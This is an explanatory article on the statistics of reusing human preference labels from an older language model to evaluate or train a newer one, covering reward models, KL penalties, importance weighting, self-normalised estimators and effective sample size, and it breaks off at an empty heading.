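# Evaluating and training new language models on human feedback collected from older ones

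## Why human feedback is tied to the model that was judged

Companies that turn language models into chatbots rely on raters, who read two answers to the same question and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train the model and often to measure it. The training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became widely known through ChatGPT and is now one of several stages in finishing a model.

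Human judgments are expensive and slow to collect. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025, revised November 2026) estimates that a single human comparison costs roughly a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a judgment from an AI model costs less than a cent. By the time the human judgments arrive, the developer has usually changed the model, so they apply to answers from an older version. Whether they are still useful for the current model's answers is partly a statistical question, which starts with how a model produces an answer.

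### Policies and preference pairs

The text a user sends is the prompt, written x, and the text the model returns is the response, written y. A model builds its response one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and at each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

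In reinforcement learning terms, a language model is a *policy*, a rule that gives each possible action a probability. Every training update changes these probabilities and so makes a new policy, even if the product keeps its name. Two policies may both be able to produce a given sentence and differ only in how often they do. This difference in frequency makes old feedback awkward to reuse.

A *preference pair* consists of two responses to one prompt and a label showing which one a rater preferred. The label is only relative because, as Lambert points out, the preferred response need only be better than the other, and both may be wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, describes such labels as judgments on which two reasonable raters may disagree, made under instructions, in a cultural context and often in a hurry.

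### From comparisons to a score

To train on comparisons, developers usually convert them into scores with the *Bradley–Terry model*, a formula from 1952 that statisticians also use to rank sports teams. It supposes that each response has a hidden score r, and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(a beats b | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, a) − r(x, b))))

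Two options with equal scores each have a 0.5 chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 raises the higher-scored option's chance to about 0.73, and a gap of 3 raises it to about 0.95. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these chances, so a score of 7 has meaning only relative to other scores.

A *reward model* is a network that learns to produce these scores. Developers typically build one by adding a small final layer to a language model so that it outputs one number for a prompt and response together. They then train the network so that the formula gives high probability to the labels raters chose, by minimising the average penalty, −ln P(chosen beats rejected), over all the pairs. The penalty is about 0.31 if the reward model scores the chosen response 1 point above the rejected one, and about 1.31 if it scores it 1 point below.

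That average covers only pairs from one particular model. Suppose model 1 writes answers of 50 to 150 words, and raters tend to prefer the longer ones because the shorter ones leave something out. A reward model fitted to these pairs could learn that longer is better, and that rule would work well on model 1's answers. If model 2 writes 600-word answers, raters might find them mostly padding, but the reward model could not have learned that from any pair in the data.

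However many of model 1's responses people label, the reward model may still not score model 2's responses well. A reward model able to match human preferences exactly could in principle learn the right score for everything, given unlimited and varied data. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) makes the more realistic assumption that human preferences are too complicated for the network to represent perfectly. The network can then only approximate them, and the approximation that best fits model 1's responses is generally not the one that best fits model 2's. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, accordingly treats the Bradley–Terry model as a local approximation, in which the score reflects whatever raters were responding to in the kinds of answers they saw.

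### Training in three steps

The standard recipe for RLHF goes as follows.

1. Developers fine-tune a pretrained language model on example prompts and answers, so that it answers questions instead of merely continuing text. Call the result model 1.
2. They sample pairs of responses from model 1, have people label them, and fit a reward model to the labels.
3. They train the language model by reinforcement learning. It writes responses to a fresh supply of prompts, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring responses more likely.

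No person needs to read anything in the last step. The reward model stands in for the raters, while the policy moves away from the one whose responses they judged. To limit the movement, developers subtract a penalty from the score, and training maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₁)

where π is the policy in training, π₁ is model 1, and β sets the strength of the penalty. *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a given prompt it is

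KL(π ‖ π₁) = Σ π(y | x) · ln( π(y | x) / π₁(y | x) )

with the sum running over all possible responses. An example with only two possible responses, one short and one long, shows how it behaves. Model 1 gives each of them half the time, and the new model gives the long one 90% of the time. The divergence is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. The unit is the nat, which simply means that the logarithm is the natural one. Had model 1 given the long response only 1% of the time, the same new model would lie about 3.8 nats away. The measure is zero when the two policies are identical and grows quickly when the new one favours responses that the old one rarely gave. It is not strictly a distance, since swapping the two models changes the answer: in the first case, from 0.37 to 0.51.

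The penalty has been part of the method since early work on language models. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) gave several reasons for it, including that it stops the policy from moving too far from the range where the reward model is valid. The penalty keeps the old labels relevant by limiting how much the model changes, not by widening that range, so weakening it allows more change but gives less assurance that the scores are meaningful.

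### How labels from model 1 reach models 2 and 3

Buying labels takes long enough for the model to move on. Lambert describes a typical contract in which the data arrives in weekly batches over six weeks. The buyer often cannot just postpone the work until a better model is ready, because the vendors schedule their raters weeks or months ahead. An invented but ordinary timeline might look like this:

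| Week | Newest model | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Model 1 | The developer samples pairs of responses from model 1 and sends them to raters. |
| 1–6 | Model 1 | Labels come back in weekly batches. |
| 7 | Model 2 | The developer fits a reward model to the labels and trains model 2 against it. |
| 8 | Model 2 | The developer wants to know how well people would like model 2. Every label on file concerns model 1. |
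| 12 | Model 3 | Another training run starts from model 2, reuses the same labels and produces model 3. |

By week 12, no rater has read a response from model 2 or model 3. Data sampled from the current model is *on-policy*, and data sampled from any other model is *off-policy*. The labels in the timeline were on-policy for model 1 but are off-policy for its successors, although the labels themselves haven't changed. Strictly speaking, they became off-policy during week 7, because the first update of the training run produced a different policy.

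Lambert notes that people who work on preference data often use "on-policy" more loosely, to mean data from the same version of the model, such as the checkpoint from which the training run starts. This is reasonable when choosing a dataset, but the math for correcting for a changed model requires the strict sense.

Developers can instead keep collecting feedback as the model trains. Ziegler and colleagues called this online collection and distinguished it from offline collection, in which all the labels concern the original model. In online collection, raters keep judging the current model's responses, and the developer periodically refits the reward model. This keeps the labeled responses close to what the current model produces, but it complicates training, and the continued labeling costs money.

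### Measuring a new model and training one

The same labels serve different purposes in weeks 8 and 12. Statisticians call the week 8 use *off-policy evaluation* and the week 12 use *off-policy learning*. *DOLCE* (2025) sets out this distinction for logged data in general. Both terms are older than chatbots. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) deals with recommender systems, where the *logging policy* is the system that served users while the data was collected, and the *target policy* is the system to be assessed. Here model 1 is the logging policy, and model 2 or 3 is the target.

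In evaluation the developer wants one number, the average rating that people would give the new model's responses. Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, write it as

V(π) = average of g(x, y), with x drawn from the usual prompts and y from the new model π

where g(x, y) is the rating a person would give. Their setting is a common one: a small set of human ratings of the old model's responses, and a larger set of responses from the new model that nobody has rated. A *proxy judge*, meaning a cheap automatic scorer such as another language model, can score both sets. The difficulty is to combine these into a fair estimate of V.

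In training, the developer wants a signal that favours better responses over worse ones. The old pairs may provide it through a reward model, as in the three steps above, or through methods that train the policy directly on the pairs.

Evaluation and training are vulnerable to different errors. A scorer that rates every response half a point too high gives the wrong average but the right ordering, which is bad for evaluation and harmless for training. Other errors do more damage in training, because each update moves the model towards whatever scores well, including responses that the reward model overrates. Ackermann and colleagues describe the usual result, overoptimisation, in which the score keeps rising while the quality of the responses, as people would judge it, stalls or falls. So labels that are good enough for a rough estimate of model 2 may be a poor basis for training model 3.

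### What can change after the labels are in

The model is not the only thing that can change between collection and use. The chance that a particular record ends up in a preference dataset (prompt x, responses a and b, verdict "a wins") is a product:

P(x) · π(a | x) · π(b | x) · P(a beats b | x)

**The model's responses** enter through the two middle factors. Every training update changes these responses, even if users and raters stay the same.

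Human feedback also depends on the distribution of prompts, P(x). A developer may collect labels on requests for summaries and later find that most users want help with code. The old labels would then cover the wrong mix of requests, even if the model's behaviour on any given prompt had not changed.

The last factor is **the raters' standards**. A developer may rewrite the instructions or hire different people, and the same people may judge differently over time. The usual way of fitting a reward model assumes that one stable set of preferences underlies all the labels. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) examines what happens if the raters' state affects their choices. If the effects are independent across people and over time, and centred on the stable preferences, they act like extra noise and average out in a large dataset, but a persistent shift may not.

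**The automatic scorer** is a tool that developers apply afterwards and is not part of the product. Its accuracy can worsen even if the scorer itself does not change. *PromptOps* (2026) uses the term *judge drift* for a fixed judge that loses agreement with human evaluation as the material it scores changes. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) asks whether judges are "future-proof", or able to assess responses from newer models than those they trained on. The scorer itself can also change. *Who Drifted* (2026) notes that if the judge is a commercial AI service, a new version or an edit to its prompt may alter its scores without notice. In either case, an error rate measured on model 1 may not hold for model 2. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that applying a correction based on one model's error rate to another model is justified only if the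 judge's errors stay effectively the same.

In real data, these changes tend to occur together. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) transfers reward models from one preference dataset to another and notes that the datasets differ simultaneously in their prompts, the source of their responses and their labelling rules, so a drop in accuracy cannot be attributed to any one of these differences.

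The distinction matters because the best-known statistical correction reaches only one of the four. An *importance weight* is the new model's probability of a response divided by the old model's probability of it, and it makes an old judgment count for more if the new model gives that response more often. For a preference pair, Ackermann and colleagues divide the whole product above, as it stands for the new model, by the same product for the old one. P(x) appears above and below the line and cancels, and so does P(a beats b | x), which leaves

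π_new(a | x) · π_new(b | x) / ( π_old(a | x) · π_old(b | x) )

A developer with access to both models can compute this ratio without collecting new judgments. But the prompt and verdict terms cancel only if the prompts and raters are the same as before. If they are not, the weight also needs a ratio for the prompts and another for the verdicts, and neither can be computed from the language models' probabilities. Weights built from those probabilities therefore correct only for the change in responses.

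## Reweighting old judgments to score a new model

If the prompts and raters stay the same and only the model changes, a developer can estimate how people would rate the new model without anyone reading its responses. The method, *importance sampling*, multiplies each old judgment by its importance weight. In advertising and recommendation, where websites use it to test new systems on old logs, it is usually called *inverse propensity scoring* (IPS).

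An example with one prompt and three possible responses shows how reweighting works. Raters either approve a response or don't, and its approval rate is the share who would approve it.

| Response | Old model's probability | New model's probability | Weight (new ÷ old) | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1/3 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.9 |

The old model's average approval is 0.6 · 0.4 + 0.3 · 0.6 + 0.1 · 0.9 = 0.51. The new model gives the popular response C much more often, so its average is 0.2 · 0.4 + 0.3 · 0.6 + 0.5 · 0.9 = 0.71. But the developer doesn't know the approval rates and has only labels on responses that the old model wrote. A simple average of those labels estimates the old model's approval, so it comes out near 0.51 instead of 0.71.

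### The derivation

Written as a sum over prompts and responses, the new model's average rating is

V(π_new) = Σ P(x) · π_new(y | x) · g(x, y)

where g(x, y) is the average rating that people would give response y, here its approval rate. Multiplying and dividing each term by the old model's probability changes nothing:

V(π_new) = Σ P(x) · π_old(y | x) · [ π_new(y | x) / π_old(y | x) ] · g(x, y)

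The ratio in brackets is the importance weight, w(x, y). The two factors in front of it give the chance that a record in the old data has this prompt and this response. The sum is therefore an average over the old data:

V(π_new) = average of w(x, y) · g(x, y), with x from the usual prompts and y from the old model

Nobody observes g directly, but a single label r, which is 1 or 0, equals g on average. With n labelled responses, the estimate is

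V̂ = (1/n) · (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ)

Only the last step is an approximation, and it introduces only sampling error. The estimator is therefore *unbiased*, meaning it would be right on average if the developer repeated the data collection many times.

We can check this on the example with 1,000 labels in exactly the expected proportions. Raters see A 600 times and approve it 240 times, see B 300 times and approve it 180 times, and see C 100 times and approve it 90 times. The weighted total is 240/3 + 180 + 90 · 5 = 710, and dividing by 1,000 gives 0.71.

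### The conditions

Calculating the weight requires the probability of each logged response under both the old and new models. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2014) uses the term "perfect logging" for when a system records these probabilities as it acts. A developer who has kept both models can also compute them afterwards by running each old response through each model with the sampling settings that were in use.

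The ratio is harder to compute for a model that runs on another company's servers. Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026), in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, report that most hosted open-weight models, and some closed ones from OpenAI and Google, can return the log-probabilities of the tokens they write. These help with the denominator, which is the old model's probability of its own response. The numerator is the new model's probability of that response, and not every service will score text that the customer supplies. Athey and colleagues also point out that providers keep many older versions available for a time. A developer can sample from an old version again to estimate how often it gave responses with some feature, such as a friendly tone, but not how likely it was to give one exact text.

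The developer doesn't need the probabilities if the new system is the old model with *best-of-N* sampling, where the model writes N responses and an automatic scorer picks the best. A response's weight then depends only on its rank. *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this to compute weights from samples alone. If the scorer ranks a response above a fraction F of the old model's responses, and exact repeats are rare, the response's weight is about N · F^(N−1). This doesn't work for a retrained model, whose probabilities need not follow any scorer's ranking.

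**Coverage.** The old model must have had some chance of giving every response the new model gives. If it had given A 70% of the time, B 30% and C never, the estimate would settle at 0.2 · 0.4 + 0.3 · 0.6 = 0.26 however many labels the developer bought. No weight can recover C's missing contribution of 0.45, because the data contain no judgments of C to reweight.

**Labels must depend only on the prompt and the response**, because the derivation uses the same g for both models. The derivation fails if raters have changed their standards, or if they know which model wrote a response and let that sway them.

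### Dividing by the weights

In a small sample, the plain estimate of the approval rate can exceed 100%. If five of ten labels fall on A (raters approve two), three on B (they approve two) and two on C (they approve both), the estimate is (2/3 + 2 + 10)/10, or about 127%.

The trouble is that C came up twice when the old model gives it once in ten times. The weights themselves reveal this. Their average over the old model's responses is Σ π_old · (π_new/π_old) = Σ π_new = 1, but in this sample it is 1.47. The *self-normalised* estimator corrects for the excess by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by n:

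V̂_SN = (w₁r₁ + … + wₙrₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ)

Here it gives 12.67/14.67, or 0.86, which is still too high but is a possible approval rate. Swaminathan and Joachims show in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning* that the result always stays within the range of the labels. If raters scored responses 1 or 2 instead of 0 or 1, the self-normalised estimate would go up by exactly 1, as it should, while the plain estimate from these ten labels would go up by 1.47. The drawback of the self-normalised estimator is a small bias, which disappears as the sample grows.

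The self-normalised estimator also needs stricter coverage, as Owen (2018) points out in *Monte Carlo*. The plain estimator still works if the old model never gives certain responses, as long as their rating is zero, because they would add nothing to the total. In the earlier example, the old model never gives C. If raters would never approve C either, the new model's true average is 0.26, which is what the plain estimator gives. The self-normalised estimator gives 0.52, because it divides by the average weight in the data, which is only 0.5.

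### Variance and effective sample size

Being right on average is little comfort if a single estimate can be far off. The variance of the plain estimator is

Var(V̂) = (1/n) · ( average of w²r² − V² )

with the average taken over the old data. In the example this is (2.46 − 0.50)/n, or 1.95/n. Most of it comes from C, which is rare but adds 5 to the total whenever it turns up and a rater approves it. For the self-normalised estimator the variance is approximately

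Var(V̂_SN) ≈ (1/n) · average of w²(r − V)²

which is 0.41/n. Subtracting V from each label makes the typical contribution of C much smaller.

V is not the best number to subtract. Jeunen and Gupta (2026), in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, study the estimator

V̂_β = β + (1/n) · ( w₁(r₁ − β) + … + wₙ(rₙ − β) )

which is unbiased for any fixed β. Jeunen and Gupta prove that self-normalising is equivalent in large samples to choosing β = V, and that the choice with the lowest variance is β = Cov(w, wr)/Var(w). In the example this is 0.94, close to the approval rate of the heavily weighted C. In practice the developer has to estimate β from the same labels, which introduces a small bias of the same order as that of self-normalising. Jeunen and Gupta still consider self-normalising a convenient default for very small samples.

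The table compares these methods with the alternative of paying people to rate 1,000 of the new model's own responses.

| Method | Variance per label | Standard error with 1,000 labels | Equivalent number of fresh labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh labels on the new model | 0.21 | 0.014 | 1,000 |
| Plain weighting | 1.95 | 0.044 | 105 |
| Self-normalised weighting | 0.41 | 0.020 | 498 |
| Best baseline (β = 0.94) | 0.32 | 0.018 | 647 |

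The last column is what *effective sample size* (ESS) is meant to capture. Normally nobody can fill it in, because it depends on approval rates that the developer doesn't know, so practitioners use a formula that needs only the weights. If every label had the same variance σ² and the weights were fixed numbers, the variance of the weighted average would be σ² · Σw² / (Σw)². That is the variance of an ordinary average of

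ESS = (Σw)² / Σw²

labels. In a large sample this is about n divided by the average of w², or equivalently n/(1 + Var(w)). In the example the average of w² is 0.6 · (1/9) + 0.3 · 1 + 0.1 · 25 = 2.87, so ESS is n/2.87, or about 35% of the sample. A thousand old labels should be worth about 350 fresh ones.

None of the weighted rows in the table shows 350, because the formula's assumptions are false here. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, trace the approximations behind the formula and conclude that it is hard to defend even as a reasonable approximation. The formula doesn't use the labels, so it gives the same value whether or not the old data can settle the question. That value is also never below 1, even for an estimator with infinite variance.

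A more practical problem is that the formula uses only the responses that were sampled. The chance that ten samples from the old model contain no C is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If those ten are seven As and three Bs, the formula gives an ESS of 7.5, whereas a sample in the expected proportions would give 3.5. The ESS is more than twice as high even though the sample contains no C, which makes up half of the new model's responses. So while a low ESS is good evidence of a problem, a high one is only weak evidence that there isn't one.

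ESS can easily become low. Schweisthal and colleagues applied their best-of-N weights to 3,973 grade-school math problems, each with one logged answer labeled correct or incorrect. With N = 1, the new system is the old model, so ESS is 3,973. At N = 256, ESS was about 25. Weighting alone was still nearly unbiased, but across six combinations of language model and scorer the average 95% confidence interval was between 0.63 and 0.74 wide, which gives almost no information about an accuracy that must lie between 0 and 1.

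### What a preference label can estimate

Preference labels only compare responses, so they can only support a *win rate*, the chance that a rater prefers the new model's response to an opponent's. According to *Preference learning made easy* (2025), a win rate against a chosen opponent is the only evaluation based on preference data alone. Other measures either conflict with the preferences or ignore how often the model gives each response. For example, the new model's accuracy at ranking old pairs may depend mostly on responses it rarely writes.

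The easiest opponent is the old model. Both responses in an old pair came from it, so one of them can stand for the opponent as it is, and only the other needs a weight. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, use each pair both ways round. If a plays the new model's part, the pair contributes w(a) when a wins, and if b plays it, the pair contributes w(b) when b wins. Averaging the two gives

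win rate of new over old = average over pairs of ½ · w(winner)

If the models are identical, every weight is 1 and the win rate is one half, as it should be.

If preferences in the three-response example follow the Bradley–Terry model, with each response's strength equal to its odds of approval (2/3 for A, 3/2 for B and 9 for C), raters prefer B to A in 69% of comparisons, C to B in 86% and C to A in 93%. The new model then beats the old one in about 69% of comparisons. The weighting doesn't require preferences to follow Bradley–Terry, which is an advantage because Xu and colleagues think its assumptions, such as that preferences never form a cycle, are probably false of real people.

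The preference data don't determine the average approval of 0.71, however. Dividing all three odds by 9 lowers the approval rates to 0.07, 0.14 and 0.5. Every comparison comes out as before, so the preference data and the win rate don't change, but the new model's average approval falls to 0.31. A developer can fit a latent Bradley–Terry score to the pairs and compare two models' average scores. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, this shows which model is better and by how much on the fitted scale, but not whether people would find either one good.

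Xu and colleagues tested their win-rate estimator on film reviews. Their old model was a small language model fine-tuned on such reviews, a sentiment classifier stood in for the raters, and further training produced a new model whose true win rate was 68.1%. The full estimator is doubly robust, meaning that it combines the weights with a model of the raters' preferences. In some runs they replaced the preference model's output with random numbers, so the estimator had to rely on the weights. The error still became small with a moderately large sample when the old model's probabilities were correct. When they took the probabilities from the wrong model (the same one before fine-tuning), adding pairs beyond the first 800 barely reduced the error. This shows fairly directly that it matters whether the old model's probabilities are known.

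Scoring the new model against a different opponent is no harder if raters already compared the old model with that same fixed opponent. The developer then weights only the old model's responses. If both responses in every pair came from the old model, the developer weights both, one to represent the new model and the other to represent the opponent.

Both responses also need weights when the developer wants the old pairs to represent those the new model would have produced, as Ackermann and colleagues do to refit a reward model. The pair's weight is then the product w(a) · w(b) from the previous section. In the example, a pair of two As has a weight of 1/9 and a pair of two Cs has a weight of 25, because pairs of Cs would make up 25% of the new model's pairs but are only 1% of the old ones. The average squared weight is 2.87² = 8.22, so ESS falls from 35% to about 12%. By this formula, a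 thousand old comparisons are worth roughly 120 new ones, although the two models differ no more than before.

### Ranked lists and sets

Raters sometimes rank more than two responses at once. *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* (Bhargava, Jain and colleagues, 2024) uses lists of K responses from a fixed pool of L candidates. The model fills the list one place at a time without repeats, so likelier responses tend to come first, and a person then ranks the list by preference. The paper defines a model's value as the probability that its first response is also the person's favourite. This measures how well the model's ordering agrees with people's, rather than its average rating or win rate. It would be useless for ordinary preference pairs, where the model draws both responses independently and the first one wins half the time whatever the model.

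The plain estimator for lists follows the same derivation as before:

IPS = average of [ π_new(list) / π_old(list) ] · (1 if the first response is the favourite, otherwise 0)

This wastes information. The person's ranking depends on which responses are in the list but not, by assumption, on the order in which the model gave them. Once the favourite is known, it is also known what the label would have been for every other order of the same responses. The *SetIPS* estimator uses this:

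SetIPS = average of [ π_new(set) / π_old(set) ] · π_new(favourite comes first | set)

A set's probability is the sum over all its orders.

Lists of two from the three-response example show why the variance falls. The old model gives B then C with probability 0.043 and C then B with probability 0.033, and the new model gives them with probabilities 0.214 and 0.3. As ordered lists their weights are 5 and 9. The set {B, C} has a weight of 6.75, the average of 5 and 9 weighted by how often the old model gives each order. This averaging always makes extreme weights less extreme. The second factor helps more. The set estimator gives a partial score whichever response comes first, whereas the ordered-list estimator scores 9 when C comes first and zero when B does. With the preferences assumed above, the variance per label falls from 2.74 to 0.97, while the quantity estimated, 0.57 for the new model,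 stays the same. Longer lists have more orders to average over. If the list contains all the candidates, there is only one set, its weight is 1, and the change of model adds no variance through the weights.

Bhargava and colleagues use a shortcut for the second factor, dividing the favourite's probability by the total probability of the responses in the set. For lists drawn in this way, the shortcut is generally exact only when the list contains every candidate. For the set {A, B}, it gives a 40% chance that A comes first under the new model, but the correct figure is 47%. So with shorter lists, their set estimator estimates a slightly different quantity from their list estimator, although they present both as unbiased for the same one.

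### The tests on synthetic data and on Nectar

Bhargava and colleagues first tried their estimators on synthetic problems with seven candidates per prompt, enough for 5,040 orderings of a full list. In each of 50 runs, they generated a good but imperfect old policy, perturbed it to make five new policies, and compared the new policies' estimated values with their true values. The default dataset was 3,000 logged lists of two responses each. They also tested a *direct method*, which fits a reward model to the old rankings and uses it to score the new policy, and doubly robust versions of both weighted estimators.

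Plain IPS did worst on full lists of seven responses, where SetIPS did well. The doubly robust version of SetIPS had the smallest error when its reward model had the right form. When the researchers added noise to the features that the reward model relied on, the direct method became worse than the weighted estimators, and SetIPS came second on lists of more than four responses. They also tested whether the estimators ranked the five policies correctly, which is easier than estimating their values. The doubly robust version was among the best at ranking throughout, and the direct method was too as long as its reward model had the right form.

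The test with real language models used 500 prompts from Nectar, a dataset with seven responses per prompt from popular chatbots. The rankings in Nectar come from an AI model, so this was not a test on human judgments. Phi-3, a small model from Microsoft, served as the old policy. The new policies were mixtures of Phi-3 and Meta's Llama 3,

π_α = (1 − α) · π_Phi-3 + α · π_Llama 3

running from pure Phi-3 at α = 0 to pure Llama 3 at α = 1, so that the task became harder as α rose. Plain IPS had the largest error at every list length. SetIPS was the most accurate for lists of more than two, ahead of the two doubly robust estimators, which were almost indistinguishable from each other.

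The direct method did well on lists of two, which are closest to ordinary preference data, but that was because the top two responses to most prompts were about equally good. The right answer was therefore nearly always close to 0.5, so a constant guess of 0.5 would also have done well, and the weights only added noise.

Bhargava and colleagues had Phi-3 and Llama 3 assign probabilities to the seven existing responses to each prompt, rather than write their own, and rescaled the probabilities to add up to 1. The old policy could therefore give any response that the new one could, and with only seven to choose from, most had a fair chance of appearing in data from 500 prompts. A chatbot writing freely can produce so many different texts that a new model's exact response will almost never be in the old log. The Nectar result shows that set weights beat list weights when coverage is close to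 guaranteed, but it hardly tests whether either would work on free text.

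## Why weights break down on long responses

In the example with three possible responses, no weight was larger than 5. The weight of a real chatbot reply can be far more extreme, because it is a product with one factor for every token:

w(x, y) = ρ₁ · ρ₂ · … · ρ_T

Here T is the number of tokens, and ρ_t is the new model's probability of token t, given the prompt and the tokens before it, divided by the old model's. The weight is the product of these ratios, so small differences compound. *Mathematical Formulations of Rollout Correction Methods in verl* (Li, 2025), the documentation of a training library, gives the example of a new model that makes each token about 1.1 times as likely. A 10-token reply then has a weight of about 2.6, and a 100-token reply has a weight of about 13,800. If the new model instead makes each token 10% less likely, the 100-token reply has a weight of about 0.00003.

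### How quickly the effective sample size falls

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, ln w = ln ρ₁ + … + ln ρ_T, and a sum of many small, independent terms tends to follow a bell curve. Suppose that over the old model's responses ln w is normally distributed with mean m and variance s². For a normal variable, the average of exp(k · ln w) is exp(km + k²s²/2). The weights must average 1, so setting k = 1 gives m = −s²/2. Setting k = 2 then gives

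average of w² = exp(−s² + 2s²) = exp(s²)

In a large sample the ESS is n divided by this average, so the share of the labels that remains effective is exp(−s²).

The KL divergence of the new model from the old is the average of ln w over the *new* model's responses. Switching from the old model's responses to the new model's raises the mean of the bell curve by s² without changing its width, so the KL divergence is −s²/2 + s² = s²/2. The ESS share, exp(−s²), therefore equals exp(−2 KL).

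If a response has 200 tokens (about 150 English words) and each ln ρ varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, the new model's probability for a token is typically within about 10% of the old one's. The variances add up to s² = 200 · 0.1² = 2, and the ESS share is exp(−2), or 13.5%. With a standard deviation of 0.2 per token, s² is 8 and the share is 0.03%, so ten thousand labels give an effective sample size of about three. If both responses in a preference pair need weights, the share is squared.

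| Tokens per response | Spread 0.1, single responses | Spread 0.1, pairs | Spread 0.2, single responses | Spread 0.2, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 61% | 37% | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| 200 | 13.5% | 1.8% | 0.03% | 0.00001% |
| 400 | 1.8% | 0.03% | 0.00001% | practically 0 |

The bell curve is only a rough guide for real responses. *RAPID* (Huang, Anupam and colleagues, 2025) examined token ratios during the training of small models and found that the differences almost always occur at single tokens or in short runs, so a few large terms can dominate the sum. The independence assumption may also be too optimistic. If a new model is more formal throughout, its deviations within a response tend to go in the same direction, and s² grows faster than the length.

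### A limit for any distribution

One inequality holds whatever the shape of the weights. The average of w² over the old model's responses equals the average of w over the new model's, because one factor of w converts one average into the other. The logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms, so

ln(average of w²) ≥ KL(π_new ‖ π_old)

and therefore, in a large sample,

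ESS ≤ n · exp(−KL)

*Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives a slightly longer derivation of the same limit. In the three-response example, the KL divergence is 0.585 nats, so the ESS share can be at most 56%. The actual share was 35%.

The limit is severe for models that have trained for a while. In some of the runs that Ackermann and colleagues plot, the policy ends up nearly 80 nats from the original model. At that distance, an ESS of 1 would require at least 5 · 10³⁴ labels. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) reports an even larger gap between a model's first-turn and second-turn policies on AIME24, a set of competition math problems. The log-ratio for a whole response averages about 142, and the paper concludes that weighting whole responses is infeasible.

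The limit works in only one direction, so a small KL divergence doesn't guarantee a large ESS. Suppose the old model gives a certain response once in a million samples and the new model gives it once in a hundred. If the models are otherwise the same, the divergence is only about 0.08 nats, but this one response has a weight of 10,000 and reduces the ESS share to 1%.

### How many labels are enough

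That last example also suggests that ESS can be too pessimistic. The variance is huge because of the rare response, which would almost certainly not appear among 1,000 labels. Leaving it out would change the estimated approval rate by at most about one percentage point.

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, show that it takes roughly exp(KL) samples to make a large error unlikely, whatever the variance. More exactly, if σ is the typical fluctuation of ln w over the new model's responses, a sample size somewhat above exp(KL + σ) is enough and one somewhat below exp(KL − σ) is too small. With too few samples, even the average weight, which should be 1, is likely to be wrong. They prove essentially the same threshold for the self-normalised estimator, so dividing by the sum of the weights doesn't substantially reduce the number of samples needed.

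One of the paper's examples can be adapted to text. Suppose a response consists of 100 independent choices between two tokens, and the old model picks the first token 50% of the time while the new model picks it 70% of the time. The KL divergence is 8.2 nats, which suggests about 3,700 labels, whereas a calculation based on the variance gives about 2.8 million. But the fluctuation is 3.9, so the theorem only places the requirement between about 80 labels and about 180,000. The threshold becomes sharper relative to the divergence as responses get longer, because the divergence grows in proportion to the length and the fluctuation only with its square root.

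*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) closes this gap with an exact condition. For the average weight, the condition is that a response drawn from the *new* model almost always has a weight far smaller than n. In the bell-curve case, half of the new model's responses have weights above exp(KL), so exp(KL) labels are too few, and log n must exceed KL by several times s. The developer can check the condition without buying labels by sampling responses from the new model and computing their weights.

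### Usually too low, occasionally far too high

If raters would approve every response in the 200-token case with s² = 8, the correct estimate is 1. The median weight is exp(−4), or about 0.02. Half of the expected total weight comes from responses with weights above 55, which the old model writes about once in 430 attempts. With 100 labels, there is a 79% chance that none of these responses appears, and the estimate then averages around 0.5. A single such response adds at least 0.55 to the estimate, and one with a weight of 1,000 adds 10. The estimator is still unbiased because a few very large overestimates balance many underestimates, but a developer who runs it once will probably get a number that is too low.

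*Effects of sampling skewness of the importance-weighted risk estimator on model selection* (2018) shows this lopsidedness in a simulation with 10,000 repetitions. The skew shrinks as the sample grows. *Numerical simulations of stochastic inflation using importance sampling* (2022) describes the same problem in cosmology, where a simulation that draws too few of the rare large weights produces an underestimate. To correct this, it assumes that ln w follows a bell curve and estimates the average from the fitted curve. This works only if the curve also fits in the tail, where there are hardly any data.

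Like the ESS formula, the standard error uses only the sampled responses, so it gives little warning when the estimate is wrong. When Chatterjee and Diaconis simulated their 100-choice example with up to a million samples, the estimated standard error stayed fairly small even where the estimate was clearly wrong. They suggest dividing the largest weight by the sum of all weights, averaging this ratio over repeated samples, and trusting the estimate only if the average is below a threshold such as 0.01. They also construct a case where this check fails because the sample has missed a response that holds half of the target's probability.

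### Positive probability and coverage

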